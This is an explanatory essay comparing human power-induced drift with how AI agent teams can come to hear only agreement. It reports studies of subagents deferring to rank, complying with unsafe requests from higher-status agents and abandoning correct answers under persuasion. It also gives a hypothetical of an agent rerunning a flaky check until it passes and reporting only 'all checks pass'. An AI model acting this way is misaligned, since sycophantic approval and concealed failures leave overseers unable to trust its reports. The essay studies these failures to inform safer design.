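# Deferential and filtered feedback: could an AI agent drift as powerful people do?

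## How an AI agent could come to hear only agreement

Powerful people tend to hear fewer objections and more praise than others. Subordinates keep doubts to themselves, advisers learn which news is welcome, and a leader who depends on both may become more confident in plans they should question. This is one proposed explanation of how power damages judgment, and psychologists have tested parts of it in experiments with people.

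An AI agent can now be in a similar position to a powerful person. It may direct other agents that follow its instructions, read the results of searches it chose to run, and answer users who agree with whatever it writes. This can mislead the agent too, because everything it produces depends on the text in front of it, and that text can leave out objections much as a minister's briefing can. The agent cannot pick up bad habits in the way a leader does, because the model's internal settings stay the same while it works.

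The question matters in practice because agent teams have grown large. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents ran an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic.

### What the agent reads

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its weights, which are numbers learned in training, determine what output it produces for a given input. The weights are fixed during use, so flattering conversations don't change them, however many there are, unless the developer later trains the model again.

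The context does change from moment to moment. It is all the text the model can read when it produces its next output, and the user's request is often a small part of it. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) points out that much of the rest comes from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), saved notes and other files. The context also contains earlier turns of the conversation, including the model's own.

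Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool might be a web search, a program that opens files or a command that runs code. The model writes a request for a tool, the software around the model carries out the request and adds the output to the context, and the model then uses the extended context to produce its next step. Tool output therefore depends on how the agent framed its request, so a search for success stories about a product will mostly return success stories.

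### Five reviewers approve a plan

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one, a job engineers call a migration. The agent plans to copy the records overnight, point the website at the new database in the morning, and then delete the old one. Before acting, it starts five other agents and asks each to review the plan.

The first agent is the deciding agent (developers often call it an orchestrator or a lead agent), which assigns the work, reads the reports and makes the final choice. The five reviewers are subagents, model instances that the deciding agent starts or directs and that report back to it. The hierarchy can be quite explicit. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes agent teams in which the lead can hold a teammate in read-only mode until the lead approves its plan. If the lead rejects the plan, the teammate must revise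 and resubmit it. Osmani compares running such a team to engineering management.

In most set-ups, a subagent knows very little about what came before. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the manual for this feature in its coding agent Claude Code, explains that a subagent normally starts without seeing the main conversation and works from a task message that the main agent writes. The exception is a "fork", which inherits the whole conversation. So if the deciding agent has read that last month's backups failed but leaves this out of its message to the five reviewers, none of them can raise the point unless they find the backup logs themselves.

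Detail is also lost when a subagent reports back. According to Anthropic, a subagent may work through tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and return a summary of one or two thousand. Only the summary enters the deciding agent's context. If a reviewer spent half its effort on concerns about the deletion step and then settled on approval, the summary may omit those concerns, and the deciding agent would not see them.

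All five reviewers report back and approve the plan. The deciding agent's context now holds its instructions, its plan, its reasons for the plan and five endorsements. The agent bases its decision whether to begin on that text. It has no other record of the reviews and no outside knowledge of which reviewers tend to go along.

A sound plan would get five approvals, but so would a flawed one if the reviewers lacked a crucial fact, noticed the flaw but played it down, or all had the same blind spot. How much the approvals should raise the deciding agent's confidence therefore depends on how often a flawed plan would get them too. Shared blind spots are a more serious problem for AI agents than for a human committee. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) explains that agents running on the same model differ only in their context and the software around them.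 When 30 such agents began building a game at the same moment, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name.

### What outlasts the session

A session is one continuous run of an agent, and the agent's context is lost when the session ends. If a deciding agent became overconfident because of five approvals, this would not change its weights. But some text passes from one session to the next, and the overconfidence could carry over through that text.

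Claude Code keeps a folder of notes that the model writes for itself, and it loads the first part of the folder's index at the start of every conversation. One of the four kinds of note that Anthropic lists is for feedback, which covers both the user's corrections and the "approaches you confirm". A user's approval can therefore carry over into later sessions. If the user confirms often and rarely corrects, the notes will presumably record mostly approval, whether or not the work was good. However, the notes are plain text, and anyone with access to the folder can read, edit or delete them.

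Something similar happens inside a long session. As the context nears its size limit, the software replaces the conversation with a summary, which developers call compaction. The summary should keep decisions and unresolved problems and drop redundant material. Anthropic warns that an overly aggressive summary can lose details that only later prove important. In the migration example, the line "all five reviewers approved" would probably survive. A remark in the third review that nobody had tested the backups is easier to lose, because that review ended in approval.

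Notes can also pass between agents. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces a scheduled process, called dreaming, that reviews past sessions, looks for patterns and reorganises the stored memory. Developers can let it update the memory automatically or check the changes first. An agent may then start work with a lesson from sessions it took no part in, without seeing the exchange that would show how well founded the lesson was.

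### Silence, praise and rank

For a powerful person, missing objections, praise in their place, and the knowledge of being in charge usually come together. For an AI agent, these are three separate pieces of text (or, for missing objections, the absence of one), so an experimenter can change any of them without changing the others.

In the migration, feedback is filtered when a reviewer notices that the plan deletes the old database too early but leaves this out of its report. The deciding agent then lacks a fact that bears on its decision. Praise, such as calling the plan exceptionally thorough, doesn't remove any facts from the report, but it may not add any information about the databases either. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to agree with or praise someone more than the facts warrant. The third factor is a role cue, a line such as "you are the team leader" in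 the deciding agent's instructions, which contains neither a fact about the plan nor an opinion of it.

Stripping compliments out of every report would be easy, but it wouldn't help if the damage comes from the missing sentence about deletion.

Some evidence suggests that rank alone can alter what a model does. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) describes an experiment in which one agent made unsafe requests to another agent of higher or lower status. The responding agent complied more often when it had the lower status. Giving in to a harmful request differs from approving a weak plan, but the result makes it plausible that reviewers who know they are subordinate will approve too readily. The result concerns only the junior agent, and whether high rank also changes the agent at the top is a separate question.

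Human users can supply all three ingredients at once. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI models, describes groups of users who addressed the model as "boss", "Sensei" or "Master". Others treated it as a divine being, and some of these gave up their own judgment entirely on questions such as marriage and career. Such a message contains a role cue in how the user addresses the model, devotion in the body and no objection. The messages alone don't show which of the three ingredients, if any, affects the model.

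### Confidence, beliefs and conduct

"Worse judgment" can likewise mean several things, and a study that finds one of them has not found the others.

The mildest form of drift is overconfidence. The deciding agent always thought the migration would work, but after five approvals it is more certain than the track record of similar forecasts justifies. Its calibration, the match between how confident it is and how often it is right, has become worse even though its answer is the same. A belief has changed when the agent answers the same question differently, for example if it first says yes and later no when asked whether one should test backups before a migration. Conduct has changed when the agent acts differently, for example if it deletes the old database without asking for the permission it would have sought a day earlier. A change of values, such as coming to treat the customers' data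 as less worth protecting, would also do its harm through the agent's conduct.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured models' confidence separately from their willingness to switch answers. The models, which are old by now, were biased towards their own earlier choice, and this raised their confidence in it. They also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed. If this pattern holds more widely, a single missing objection could matter a good deal, because the model would have reacted to it most.

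Beliefs and conduct come apart as well. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, put the same question to a model before and after it had taken in further text. In their notation, the comparison runs from p(y | x, ∅), the probability of answer y to question x with an empty context, to p(y | x, c), the probability of that answer once context c has built up. They made a parallel comparison for actions, in which the model had to choose a tool and the choice implied a stance. After another model had tried to persuade it, GPT-5 shifted its stated belief in 72.7% of cases and its behaviour in only 43.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 went the other way after a debate, with 24.9% for stated beliefs and 40.0% for behaviour. Anyone who had measured only one of the two would have misjudged the other, in opposite directions for the two models. (These models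 heard arguments against their position, so the figures are no evidence about the effects of agreement.)

The link between what models say and what they do is even weaker for values. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that ten models stated in a questionnaire with their choices in concrete scenarios, and found a mean correlation of 0.32. The 47 human participants did only slightly better, at 0.41. An agent's assurance that it still cares about customer data is therefore weak evidence of what it will do with the old database.

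Drift is a change in an agent's confidence, beliefs or conduct during use that new evidence does not justify. If a reviewer discovers that the new database cannot store one type of record, and the deciding agent drops its plan, the agent has learned something rather than drifted. A before-and-after comparison therefore cannot establish drift until someone has also judged whether the text in between justified the change. Drift can make an agent more cautious as well as bolder. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, includes "caution that builds up" among the topics specific to that model.

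### Two differences from a human ruler

A ruler making a decision has usually had years of flattery, and has settled habits and advisers who hold their positions because they are agreeable. The deciding agent has no such history. Apart from saved notes and whatever training left in the weights, any effect of agreement has to come from the text of the current task, perhaps from no more than five short reports. This makes the effect easier to look for, because one can give a fresh session the same plan without the approvals, ask for the same decision, and compare the results, which is impossible with a ruler.

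The other difference is that people can deliberately rewrite an agent's inputs. Developers decide what the standing instructions contain, how the agent asks for reviews and what a summary must keep, and they can change these at short notice. Anthropic, for example, removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models and measured no loss on its coding tests. Developers can also build in dissent. Osmani describes a team in which one member plays devil's advocate, and Anthropic offers developers a separate grader that works in its own context, away from the reasoning of the agent whose output it marks. But developers can also remove dissent by accident. If a developer who wants shorter reports tells the five reviewers to return only a verdict, their reservations won't reach the deciding agent, even though no reviewer had any reason to hide them.

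## What power does to the feedback people receive and to their judgment

Power reduces the objections people hear and tends to make them give less weight to the advice they still get. Surveys of executives cannot easily separate these two effects, but laboratory experiments can, because the experimenter can give everyone the same advice and vary only how powerful they feel.

### How bad news gets lost on the way up

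People are reluctant to pass on bad news even to a stranger. In a 1970 experiment by the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser, participants learned that another person had very good or very bad news waiting at home. They passed on good news more readily than bad, which Rosen and Tesser called the MUM effect, for keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages. Since nobody in the experiment had power over anyone else, rank can't be the whole explanation for why people keep quiet at work.

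People have more reason to keep quiet with a boss, who can hold bad news against the person who brings it. In 2000 the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken described "organisational silence", in which many employees know about a problem and hardly anyone tells management. They traced it partly to managers who fear negative feedback and regard dissent as unhealthy. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) recounts a later theoretical paper in which Morrison and Naomi Rothman argued that power itself makes leaders unreceptive to what employees tell them. An employee who has seen a manager brush off two warnings has less reason to offer a third, so leaders' inattention probably makes employees speak up even less.

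### Why a sensible employee agrees with the boss

The economist Canice Prendergast showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) that ordinary performance pay can turn employees into yes men, even if they don't fear the boss, when the boss has only a personal opinion to judge their work by.

In the model described in Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a boss wants to know some number X, such as how many weeks a project will take. An employee investigates and produces an estimate, S, which is more accurate the harder the employee works. The boss has a rougher estimate, B. If nobody will ever learn more about X than this, the boss cannot pay for accuracy directly, and instead pays more the closer the employee's report is to B. This rewards effort because careful work brings S closer to the truth, and B is also somewhere near the truth, so on average a careful employee's estimate will be closer to B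 than a lazy one's.

The trouble starts when the employee has some idea of what the boss thinks. Call this guess H. The best-paid report is now the employee's best prediction of B, and that prediction draws on H as well as S. If all the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the report works out as:

report = (1 − w) × S + w × H, where w = (σ_S² + σ_B²) / (σ_S² + σ_B² + σ_H²)

Here σ_S is the typical error in the employee's estimate, σ_B the typical error in the boss's, and σ_H the typical error in the employee's guess about the boss's opinion. If the employee has no idea what the boss thinks, σ_H is very large, so w is close to 0 and the report is honest. If the employee knows the boss's opinion exactly, σ_H is 0, so w is 1 and the report repeats that opinion. The employee then has no reason to investigate, because the findings would not affect the report or the pay.

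Suppose the employee's estimate is typically off by one week, the boss's by two, and the employee's guess of the boss's estimate by about 2.2. Then w is one half. If the investigation points to 12 weeks and the employee thinks the boss expects 8, the employee will report 10. Even a boss who knows that employees do this can't fully undo it, because the boss doesn't know what the employee guessed. Working backwards from the report gives an estimate that is typically off by about 2.4 weeks, which is worse than the boss's own estimate and much worse than the employee's original one.

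Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better without incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for more honesty, and that the pressure to conform will probably lead to more centralised decisions. More oversight is not a simple cure, because a firm that monitors its supervisors' decisions directly can create yes men, as Prendergast and Topel (1993) warn in *Favoritism in Organizations*. An independent check on what the worker reports does remove the incentive to agree with the boss. For example, if everyone will know next month how long a project took, the boss can wait and reward accuracy.

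Advisers can also slant their advice when nobody pays them to agree. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker about several projects and wants almost the same thing, except that the adviser gives no weight to what the decision-maker would gain by rejecting every project. Because the decision-maker might reject them all, the adviser recommends a project that will look convincing, even when another would leave both of them better off.

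These models don't measure how common such behaviour is, but they show that employees' silence is weak evidence of cowardice or bad character. Replacing the employees would not help if the new ones faced the same incentives.

### Flattered chief executives

The best-known field evidence on flattery comes from large companies. In *Set up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) used surveys of American chief executives, other top managers and board members from 2001 to 2007. They studied flattery together with what they call opinion conformity, which means voicing agreement with a view the chief executive already holds. They measured overconfidence by how far chief executives' ratings of their own strategic judgment and leadership exceeded the ratings their peers gave them.

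Chief executives of high social standing received more flattery and agreement. Those who received a lot of both were more overconfident and less likely to change strategy when the company did badly. According to Social Science Space (2013), colleagues and close subordinates admitted to a modest average of 3.64 slightly exaggerated compliments about the chief executive's strategic insight over 12 months, though people may well under-report their own flattery. Kellogg School of Management, where Stern worked, reported that heavy flattery combined with long underperformance could raise a chief executive's likelihood of dismissal by as much as 64%.

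Roberto (2012) points out that flattery was linked to company performance only indirectly. It raised executives' self-confidence, which made them less likely to change strategy once results worsened. Flattery might therefore do no harm for years to an executive with a good strategy.

This study cannot separate the effects of praise, a lack of objections and rank, since chief executives usually experience all three at once. Executives who are already sure of themselves may also invite more agreement, which could explain part of the link. But the survey covers real decisions by people with real power, which few of the laboratory studies do.

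An executive who takes flattery as a sign of support could also be badly wrong. INSEAD Knowledge describes research by Gareth Keeves, James Westphal and Michael McDonald, who found that managers quickly come to resent a chief executive they flatter.

Some powerful people do doubt the praise they receive. *Poisoned Praise* (Kunstman, Fitzpatrick and Smith, 2018) reports two experiments, the first of which was preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their predictions and methods of analysis in advance. In that experiment, they gave 121 students the role of boss, subordinate or equal partner. Bosses controlled raffle money and research credits and expected to evaluate their partner. Each participant wrote a short piece on how their personality resembled an animal's, then received warm praise from a fictitious partner. The researchers asked how far participants attributed the praise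 to the partner's motives, such as wanting to be liked, and how far to their own qualities. Bosses discounted the praise more than subordinates or equals did.

In the second experiment, with 140 participants, half received neutral feedback that called their essay "fine", and bosses also discounted this more than subordinates did. This suggests that discounting feedback is a poor defence against flattery, because a leader who dismisses whatever subordinates say will also dismiss honest assessments. Praise still had some effect. Participants who received it felt more superior than those who received neutral feedback, and this difference did not depend significantly on their rank. Kunstman and colleagues did not test criticism, so it is unclear whether bosses discount criticism too.

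### The same advice, given less weight

In an early experiment on how power affects the people who hold it, published in 1972, David Kipnis had 28 students supervise a simulated task and told half of them that they could use several institutional powers to motivate their subordinates. Almost all of that half used them, and they thought less of their subordinates' work than the other students did. But in a small replication, *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013), participants hardly ever used their powers across 28 leadership attempts, whatever they had been told. Both studies were too small for either result to deserve much weight.

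See and colleagues provide firmer evidence, from one survey and three studies with an estimation task. The task has a simple structure. A participant estimates a quantity, sees another person's estimate, and may then revise. The measure is called weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a person first estimates 10, hears 20 from an adviser and settles on 12, their weight on advice is 0.2. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it outright. When two people are about equally well informed, the best simple policy is to split the difference, which gives a weight of 0.5. Most people give advice less weight than that, whether or not they have power.

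In the survey, 208 incoming business students rated their own power and confidence at work, and an average of four colleagues per student rated how open the student was to advice. Students who reported more power were rated slightly less open to advice, but only after the researchers adjusted for gender, length of acquaintance and how good a leader the colleagues thought the student was. The raw correlation was −0.09, compared with −0.33 among 63 undergraduates who rated how powerful they were in their relationships and then estimated university tuition fees.

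Neither result shows that power was the cause, so the researchers next made some participants feel powerful. They had 254 adults estimate the value of coins in three jars and then write for two minutes about a past experience. One group described a time when they had power, another a time when they lacked it, and a control group described recent meals. Everyone then saw the same advice, the correct answer rounded to the nearest dollar. The high-power group gave it a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the low-power group and 0.26 for the controls. The high-power group was also more confident in its first answers, although those answers were no more accurate. Because the control and low-power groups behaved alike, the difference seems to come from feeling powerful rather than from feeling weak.

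The last experiment tested whether this does any harm, using real advice of mixed quality from earlier participants. The 126 undergraduates again estimated tuition fees, and both groups were equally accurate at first. After seeing the advice, the high-power group was off by an average of $10,015 and the low-power group by $8,748, a difference that falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.086). The groups differed more clearly when compared with how they would have done by always averaging their own estimates with their adviser's. The high-power group did $1,542 worse than that, and the low-power group only $498 worse. The high-power participants were nevertheless more confident, overestimating their number of correct answers by 2.8 out of seven, against 2.1 in the low-power group.

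These participants received the same advice as everyone else, or advice of the same average quality, and nobody flattered them or withheld objections. Their judgment still changed, so filtered feedback explains only part of what power does to people. A leader with candid advisers could still make less accurate judgments, because the leader would give their advice less weight.

The project estimate shows how the two effects combine. The employee found that the project would take 12 weeks, and the boss expected 8. If the employee reports 12 and the boss gives the report a weight of 0.28, the boss's estimate becomes 9.1 weeks. If the employee lowers the reported figure to 10 and the boss gives it a weight of only 0.19, the estimate becomes 8.4. Honest reporting would recover some of the lost accuracy, but the boss would still give the report too little weight.

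### Ignoring the experts

In *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012) used almost the same method to test whether expertise makes a difference. In their first experiment, 107 students guessed people's weights from photographs and earned a dollar for each guess within ten pounds. Participants who had written about having power completely ignored good advice on 65.6% of their judgments, compared with 34.2% in the control group and 25.7% in the low-power group.

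A later experiment told participants how well their adviser had done before. Low-power participants ignored the advice on only 6.7% of judgments when the adviser was among the top 5% of performers, and on 31.0% when the adviser was average. High-power participants ignored it on 56.0% and 53.3% of judgments respectively, so the adviser's record made no real difference to them. Tost and colleagues attribute this to rivalry. Powerful participants who had an expert adviser reported feeling more competitive, and those who felt more competitive were more confident in their own guesses.

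To test the explanation, the researchers made all 202 participants in a final experiment feel powerful. They told some that they would later compete with their adviser and others that they would cooperate. Those who expected to compete ignored expert advice on 38.7% of judgments, compared with 15.1% for those who expected to cooperate. If this is right, a powerful person may listen to an expert who appears to be on the same side.

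The size of these effects is a reason for caution. Both teams ran a version with jars of coins and nearly identical writing exercises, and their results are far apart:

| Experiment | Task | Weight on advice, low power | Weight on advice, high power |
|---|---|---|---|
| See and colleagues, third study | Coins in jars | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| See and colleagues, fourth study | Tuition fees | 0.25 | 0.19 |
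| Tost and colleagues, second experiment | Coins in jars | 0.63 | 0.14 |

Tost and colleagues paid students in a laboratory, while See and colleagues recruited adults online, but it's hard to see why that would make the effect five times as large. Another reason to doubt the larger effect is that Harvard has since concluded that Tost's coauthor Francesca Gino committed research misconduct in other papers, and it revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. Gino denies the allegations, and Harvard's findings did not concern the paper with Tost. The smaller estimates from See and colleagues are still the safer guide.

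### Can a writing exercise make someone powerful?

Most of this evidence comes from studies in which participants spent a few minutes writing about the past. Attempts to replicate studies that use such methods have had mixed results. In 2015 Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated an experiment on expansive body postures with 200 participants. Those who held the postures said they felt more powerful, but the researchers found no effect on hormones or on willingness to take risks. A year later a project called Many Labs 3 retested ten psychology findings at about 20 universities. It could not reproduce the finding that people who recall having power become worse at taking another person's perspective.

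Neither attempt tested advice-taking, so See and colleagues' result has not failed a replication. Its effect is small, though, and it came from similar methods. Participants in the coin experiment did report feeling different. On a nine-point scale, the high-power group rated the remembered situation 6.9 for power, and the low-power group rated it 3.5. But the posture study showed that people can report feeling different without acting differently.

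Feeling powerful is also different from having power. Briñol, Petty and colleagues (2017), in *Power and Persuasion*, note that most people often feel powerful in daily life, whether or not they hold a powerful position. A manager's position gives them control over other people's pay and prospects, which a writing exercise does not. Foulk describes a field experiment on people who held such positions. Researchers followed 108 managers and leaders at their normal jobs for ten workdays and used an exercise to make them feel powerful on half of those days. They compared how the same people treated others, and felt others treated them, on the two kinds of day. The results largely fit Lord Acton's view that power tends to corrupt. But the study looked at how managers and their colleagues treated one another, so it provides little evidence about whether the managers' decisions got worse.

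### When power helps

Power doesn't always make people inattentive. In *When Power Does Not Corrupt* (Overbeck and Park, 2001), 82 students played either professors or students in an hour-long e-mail exchange with four scripted characters. The professors decided whether to grant requests, such as a meeting about a late paper, and the students had to accept the decision. Afterwards, the professors remembered an average of 5.8 of the 12 relevant facts about the characters, while the students remembered 1.6. The professors were also better at recalling who had said what and at telling the four personalities apart.

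The professors may have read more closely because they had to make a decision. A second study therefore gave the low-power participants extra questions about the replies they received, and used the roles of judge and attorney, which were new to everyone. The judges still remembered more facts than the attorneys, 5.3 compared with 2.6. In a third study, the powerful participants' advantage could shrink when a task directed their attention to the organisation rather than its people. So what powerful people notice seems to depend on what their job requires.

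This is compatible with the advice experiments, because people can remember what a subordinate said without being persuaded by it. A judge might recall every detail of an attorney's objection and still overrule it too quickly. In *Power Reduces the Press of the Situation*, Galinsky, Magee and colleagues (2008) offer a broader explanation, arguing that powerful people use information that serves their current goal and are less affected by the rest, including other people's opinions.

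Being less affected can be an advantage. In one of their experiments, 52 students invented names for pastas, chemical elements and painkillers after seeing examples they were told not to copy. Among students who had first completed words such as "boss" and "authority", 40% of the new names avoided the endings used in the examples, compared with 18% among the others. Someone who is hard to influence will resist misleading examples as well as useful ones, and a chief executive would lose nothing by ignoring flattery.

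Briñol, Petty and their colleagues argue that power can increase or reduce persuasion. One reason is that people can be more or less confident in their own thoughts, such as the thought that doughnuts are unhealthy. In an earlier experiment by the same group, participants with more power had more confidence in the thoughts behind their attitude to a vaccination policy. If power generally has this effect, it will amplify whatever thoughts people already have. For example, it will make a manager surer of a plan's weaknesses or its strengths, depending on which the manager has just been thinking about.

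This would make missing objections more harmful to a powerful person than to anyone else. Subordinates who keep their doubts to themselves leave the leader with mostly favourable thoughts about the plan, and feeling powerful then makes the leader trust those thoughts more. None of the experiments described here both removed objections and varied power, so the size of any combined effect is unknown. See and colleagues suggest that powerful people might take as much advice as others if they heard it before forming their own view, because they would not yet have a judgment to feel confident about.

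## How objections drop out of an agent's inputs

A subagent's objections can fail to reach the deciding agent even though the subagent, unlike most employees who keep quiet in front of a boss, has no pay or promotion to protect. Some objections never arise because the subagent defers to rank or lacks a fact it needed. Others are lost when a summary reduces a warning to a passing remark. Tool outputs and users' replies can also leave out objections, for different reasons. Researchers have measured some of the losses from rank and summaries, but the claims about tools and users rest mostly on inference.

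### Reviewers that give way to rank

*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, by Anvesh Rao Vijjini and colleagues, found that low-status agents were more willing to carry out unsafe requests. It also tested ordinary persuasion. The researchers wrote 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or lead developer and junior developer, and used the 11 that had a suitable topic, such as health or finance. One agent in each pair then tried to change the other's mind. GPT-5 judged whether the persuasion had worked, and human annotators agreed with it about four times in five.

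All six models were easier to persuade when the persuader had the higher status. High-status persuaders succeeded with GPT-5 in 18.2% of conversations, and low-status ones in 15.7%. For the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 30.9% and 25.0%.

Some of these gaps could be noise. The 6.1-point gap for Llama 3.1 8B was statistically significant, but the 1.6-point gap for the larger Llama 3.1 70B was not. Vijjini and colleagues suggest that larger models may be less swayed by rank. However, the 70B model's gap is more than five points in their turn-by-turn figures, so the comparison is weak evidence for this.

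The effect appeared early and did not grow. GPT-5's gap was 2.9 points at the fifth turn, 3.0 at the tenth and 2.8 at the fifteenth, while Qwen's shrank from 5.9 to 5.5 and then 5.1. When the researchers told GPT-5 to show no authority bias, the gap almost vanished, but persuasion of any kind also became rare, with high-status persuaders succeeding in 1.8% of conversations and low-status ones in 1.6%.

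Nobody asked these agents to review a plan, so applying the result to junior reviewers is still an inference.

An agent may defer more to a title that suggests expertise than to one that suggests formal rank. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had two agents discuss for 12 turns which of two pieces of writing was better. One played an ordinary member of the public, and the other had one of nine authoritative roles. The researchers recorded the authoritative agent's choice after its first message, then measured how often the other agent made the same choice before and after hearing from the authoritative agent. On one set of texts, GPT-4o agents matched an "expert" in 50.0% of cases beforehand and 63.3% by the fourth turn. On another set, agreement rose by about eight points when the role was based on knowledge, such as specialist or attorney, and by about two when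 it was based on position, such as judge or foreman.

Part of this happens whenever two agents talk. On that second set, agreement also rose from 91.3% to 98.8% when both agents played ordinary members of the public. Choi and colleagues attribute the influence of authority to authoritative agents keeping to their first choice while ordinary ones were flexible. An authoritative agent that scored both texts equally had no such influence. A deciding agent that sends out its own plan for review has already taken a side, so its reviewers have a position to defer to.

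Choosing between two texts has no correct answer, so that experiment can't show whether deference led to worse choices. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a medical task with a correct answer. Five agents handled a patient's case in turn. The first added risk scores, and the second applied clinical guidelines and recommended the correct treatment. The third played a senior clinician with strong biases and proposed a worse treatment. The fourth audited the record, and the fifth wrote the final plan.

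The last two agents chose the correct treatment in all ten runs where they were told nothing about the clinician's standing. In the ten other runs, their instructions described the clinician as highly experienced, while noting that authorities can be wrong, and they chose the worse treatment every time. The correct recommendation was in the record throughout. This was only 20 runs of a single set-up. The auditor also had little room to object, because its job was to check for allergies, dosing errors and plainly dangerous treatments, though reviewers with narrow jobs are common in practice too.

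### Why agents defer to one another

A common explanation for sycophancy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If people prefer agreement, the model learns to agree. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tested this explanation by comparing models trained this way with their base models, which had only learned to predict text.

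One study used multiple-choice questions on subjects such as history and philosophy, and kept only those that the model answered correctly and confidently on its own. It then showed the model arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B gave up its correct answer on 75.75% of 400 questions. In 10 of 12 comparisons across four model families, base models gave up correct answers at least as often as versions with further training, so the tendency seems to exist before RLHF begins.

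In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini similarly suggests that models copy the way people behave in the human conversations they learn from. The persuasion results fit this explanation, since the gap between high-status and low-status persuaders was 3.4 points in a Mistral model trained on example answers and 3.8 points in one further trained on preferences. RLHF may still make the problem worse. Kumarappan and Mujoo cite a formal result by Shapira and colleagues that it can amplify a tendency the base model already has.

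None of the agents in the multiple-choice experiment had any rank, and much of their influence came from the claim that they all agreed. When the researchers removed the models' names and the closing line saying that all three agreed, the same arguments succeeded on only 35.75% of questions. Restoring an anonymous version of the closing line raised that to 81.0%. In the migration, this would matter if the reviewers could see one another's reports, since a note that the first four had approved might sway the fifth. These were small models, though, and the strongest current ones may be harder to sway.

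### What the reviewers never learn

A reviewer that shows no deference can still miss a flaw if the deciding agent's message leaves out the relevant fact. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models build AI agents, measured this kind of omission. A lead agent passed work to a coding subagent through two free-text fields, and each call started a new conversation. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the lead agent knew the name of a data field that the subagent needed but never passed it on. The true rate is probably higher, because the count excludes names that the lead agent passed on only after the subagent had written the code.

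Most of these losses occurred in compliance-review tasks, where the affected builds averaged 0.18 and the others 0.44. The missing name might not explain the whole difference, since harder builds may have had both more losses and lower scores.

The wording of a request can have the same effect even when no detail is missing. If the deciding agent writes "check that the copying script is correct", the reviewer will examine the script and may never look at the deletion step. A request to find the most likely way the plan could lose data would lead the reviewer to that step. The deciding agent writes its request after it has settled on a plan, so it will probably ask about the risks it has already considered. This last point is an inference, and *AppSci-Bench* counted only lost details.

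A fresh context doesn't give a reviewer new knowledge, either. If training had left the model with a false belief about how the new database stores dates, all five reviewers in the migration would probably share it.

### Tests and searches that return agreement

A test gives the same result whoever runs it, so deference doesn't distort tool output as it can distort a subordinate's feedback. But the agent chooses which test to run, what to search for and when to stop. Any of these choices can keep an objection out of its context, even if every output is accurate.

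Suppose 1% of the customer records contain a character that the new database cannot store, and all of them date from before 2015. The deciding agent tests the new database by copying in 1,000 records from this year, and all of them arrive intact. This test would have succeeded with or without the fault, so it gives the agent no evidence of whether the fault exists. A random sample of 300 records from the whole database would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty record.

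An agent can also lose objections by rerunning a check until it passes. Suppose a check catches a flaw only 70% of the time, because the flaw's appearance depends on how busy the system is. An agent that runs the check once will miss the flaw 30% of the time. If it dismisses each failure as a glitch and runs the check up to five times, it will get a pass 83% of the time. The earlier failures remain in its context at first, but they are lost if the agent reports only that "all checks pass".

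An agent can run a one-sided search without meaning to. A search for how to delete an old database after a migration will mostly return instructions for deleting it, and may never return a page that advises waiting a month. These examples are illustrations and don't show how often agents search or test this way.

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why nobody may notice the problem afterwards. An agent that hesitated between two queries can send a search engine exactly the same text as an agent that was sure of one. The results look relevant and complete, and the next agent to use them sees no sign of the hesitation. This is largely an argument, but Shi and colleagues also found that models were less overconfident about an earlier step's output when they received a signal of how uncertain that step had been.

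Popularity can also bias a search. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, ten agents investigated a false news story. Seven searched quickly and favoured prominent sources with large audiences, while three checked specialist sources, where a correction had appeared. A summarising agent read their reports over five rounds. In six of ten runs, it finally sided with the more numerous reports based on popular sources and declared the story true, although the correct objection had reached it. The researchers deliberately created the imbalance between the two groups, so the result doesn't show how often such errors happen in practice.

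Models may also question tool output less than they question other agents. When Kumarappan and Mujoo presented their wrong arguments as the result of a tool call, Llama 3.1 8B gave up its correct answer on 98.0% of questions, compared with 75.75% when the same arguments came from three named models. Deliberately poor arguments succeeded on 30.25% of questions when they came from named models and on 99.75% when they came from a tool. If larger models behave similarly, an agent will be least critical of the input it has the most control over.

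### Users who approve without reading

Most users have no reason to flatter an agent, but they are often busy. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an engineer's account of working with Claude Code, Garg (2026) considered making the lead agent ask for approval before starting any subagents. Garg dropped the idea, partly because the requests would soon have been approved "on autopilot".
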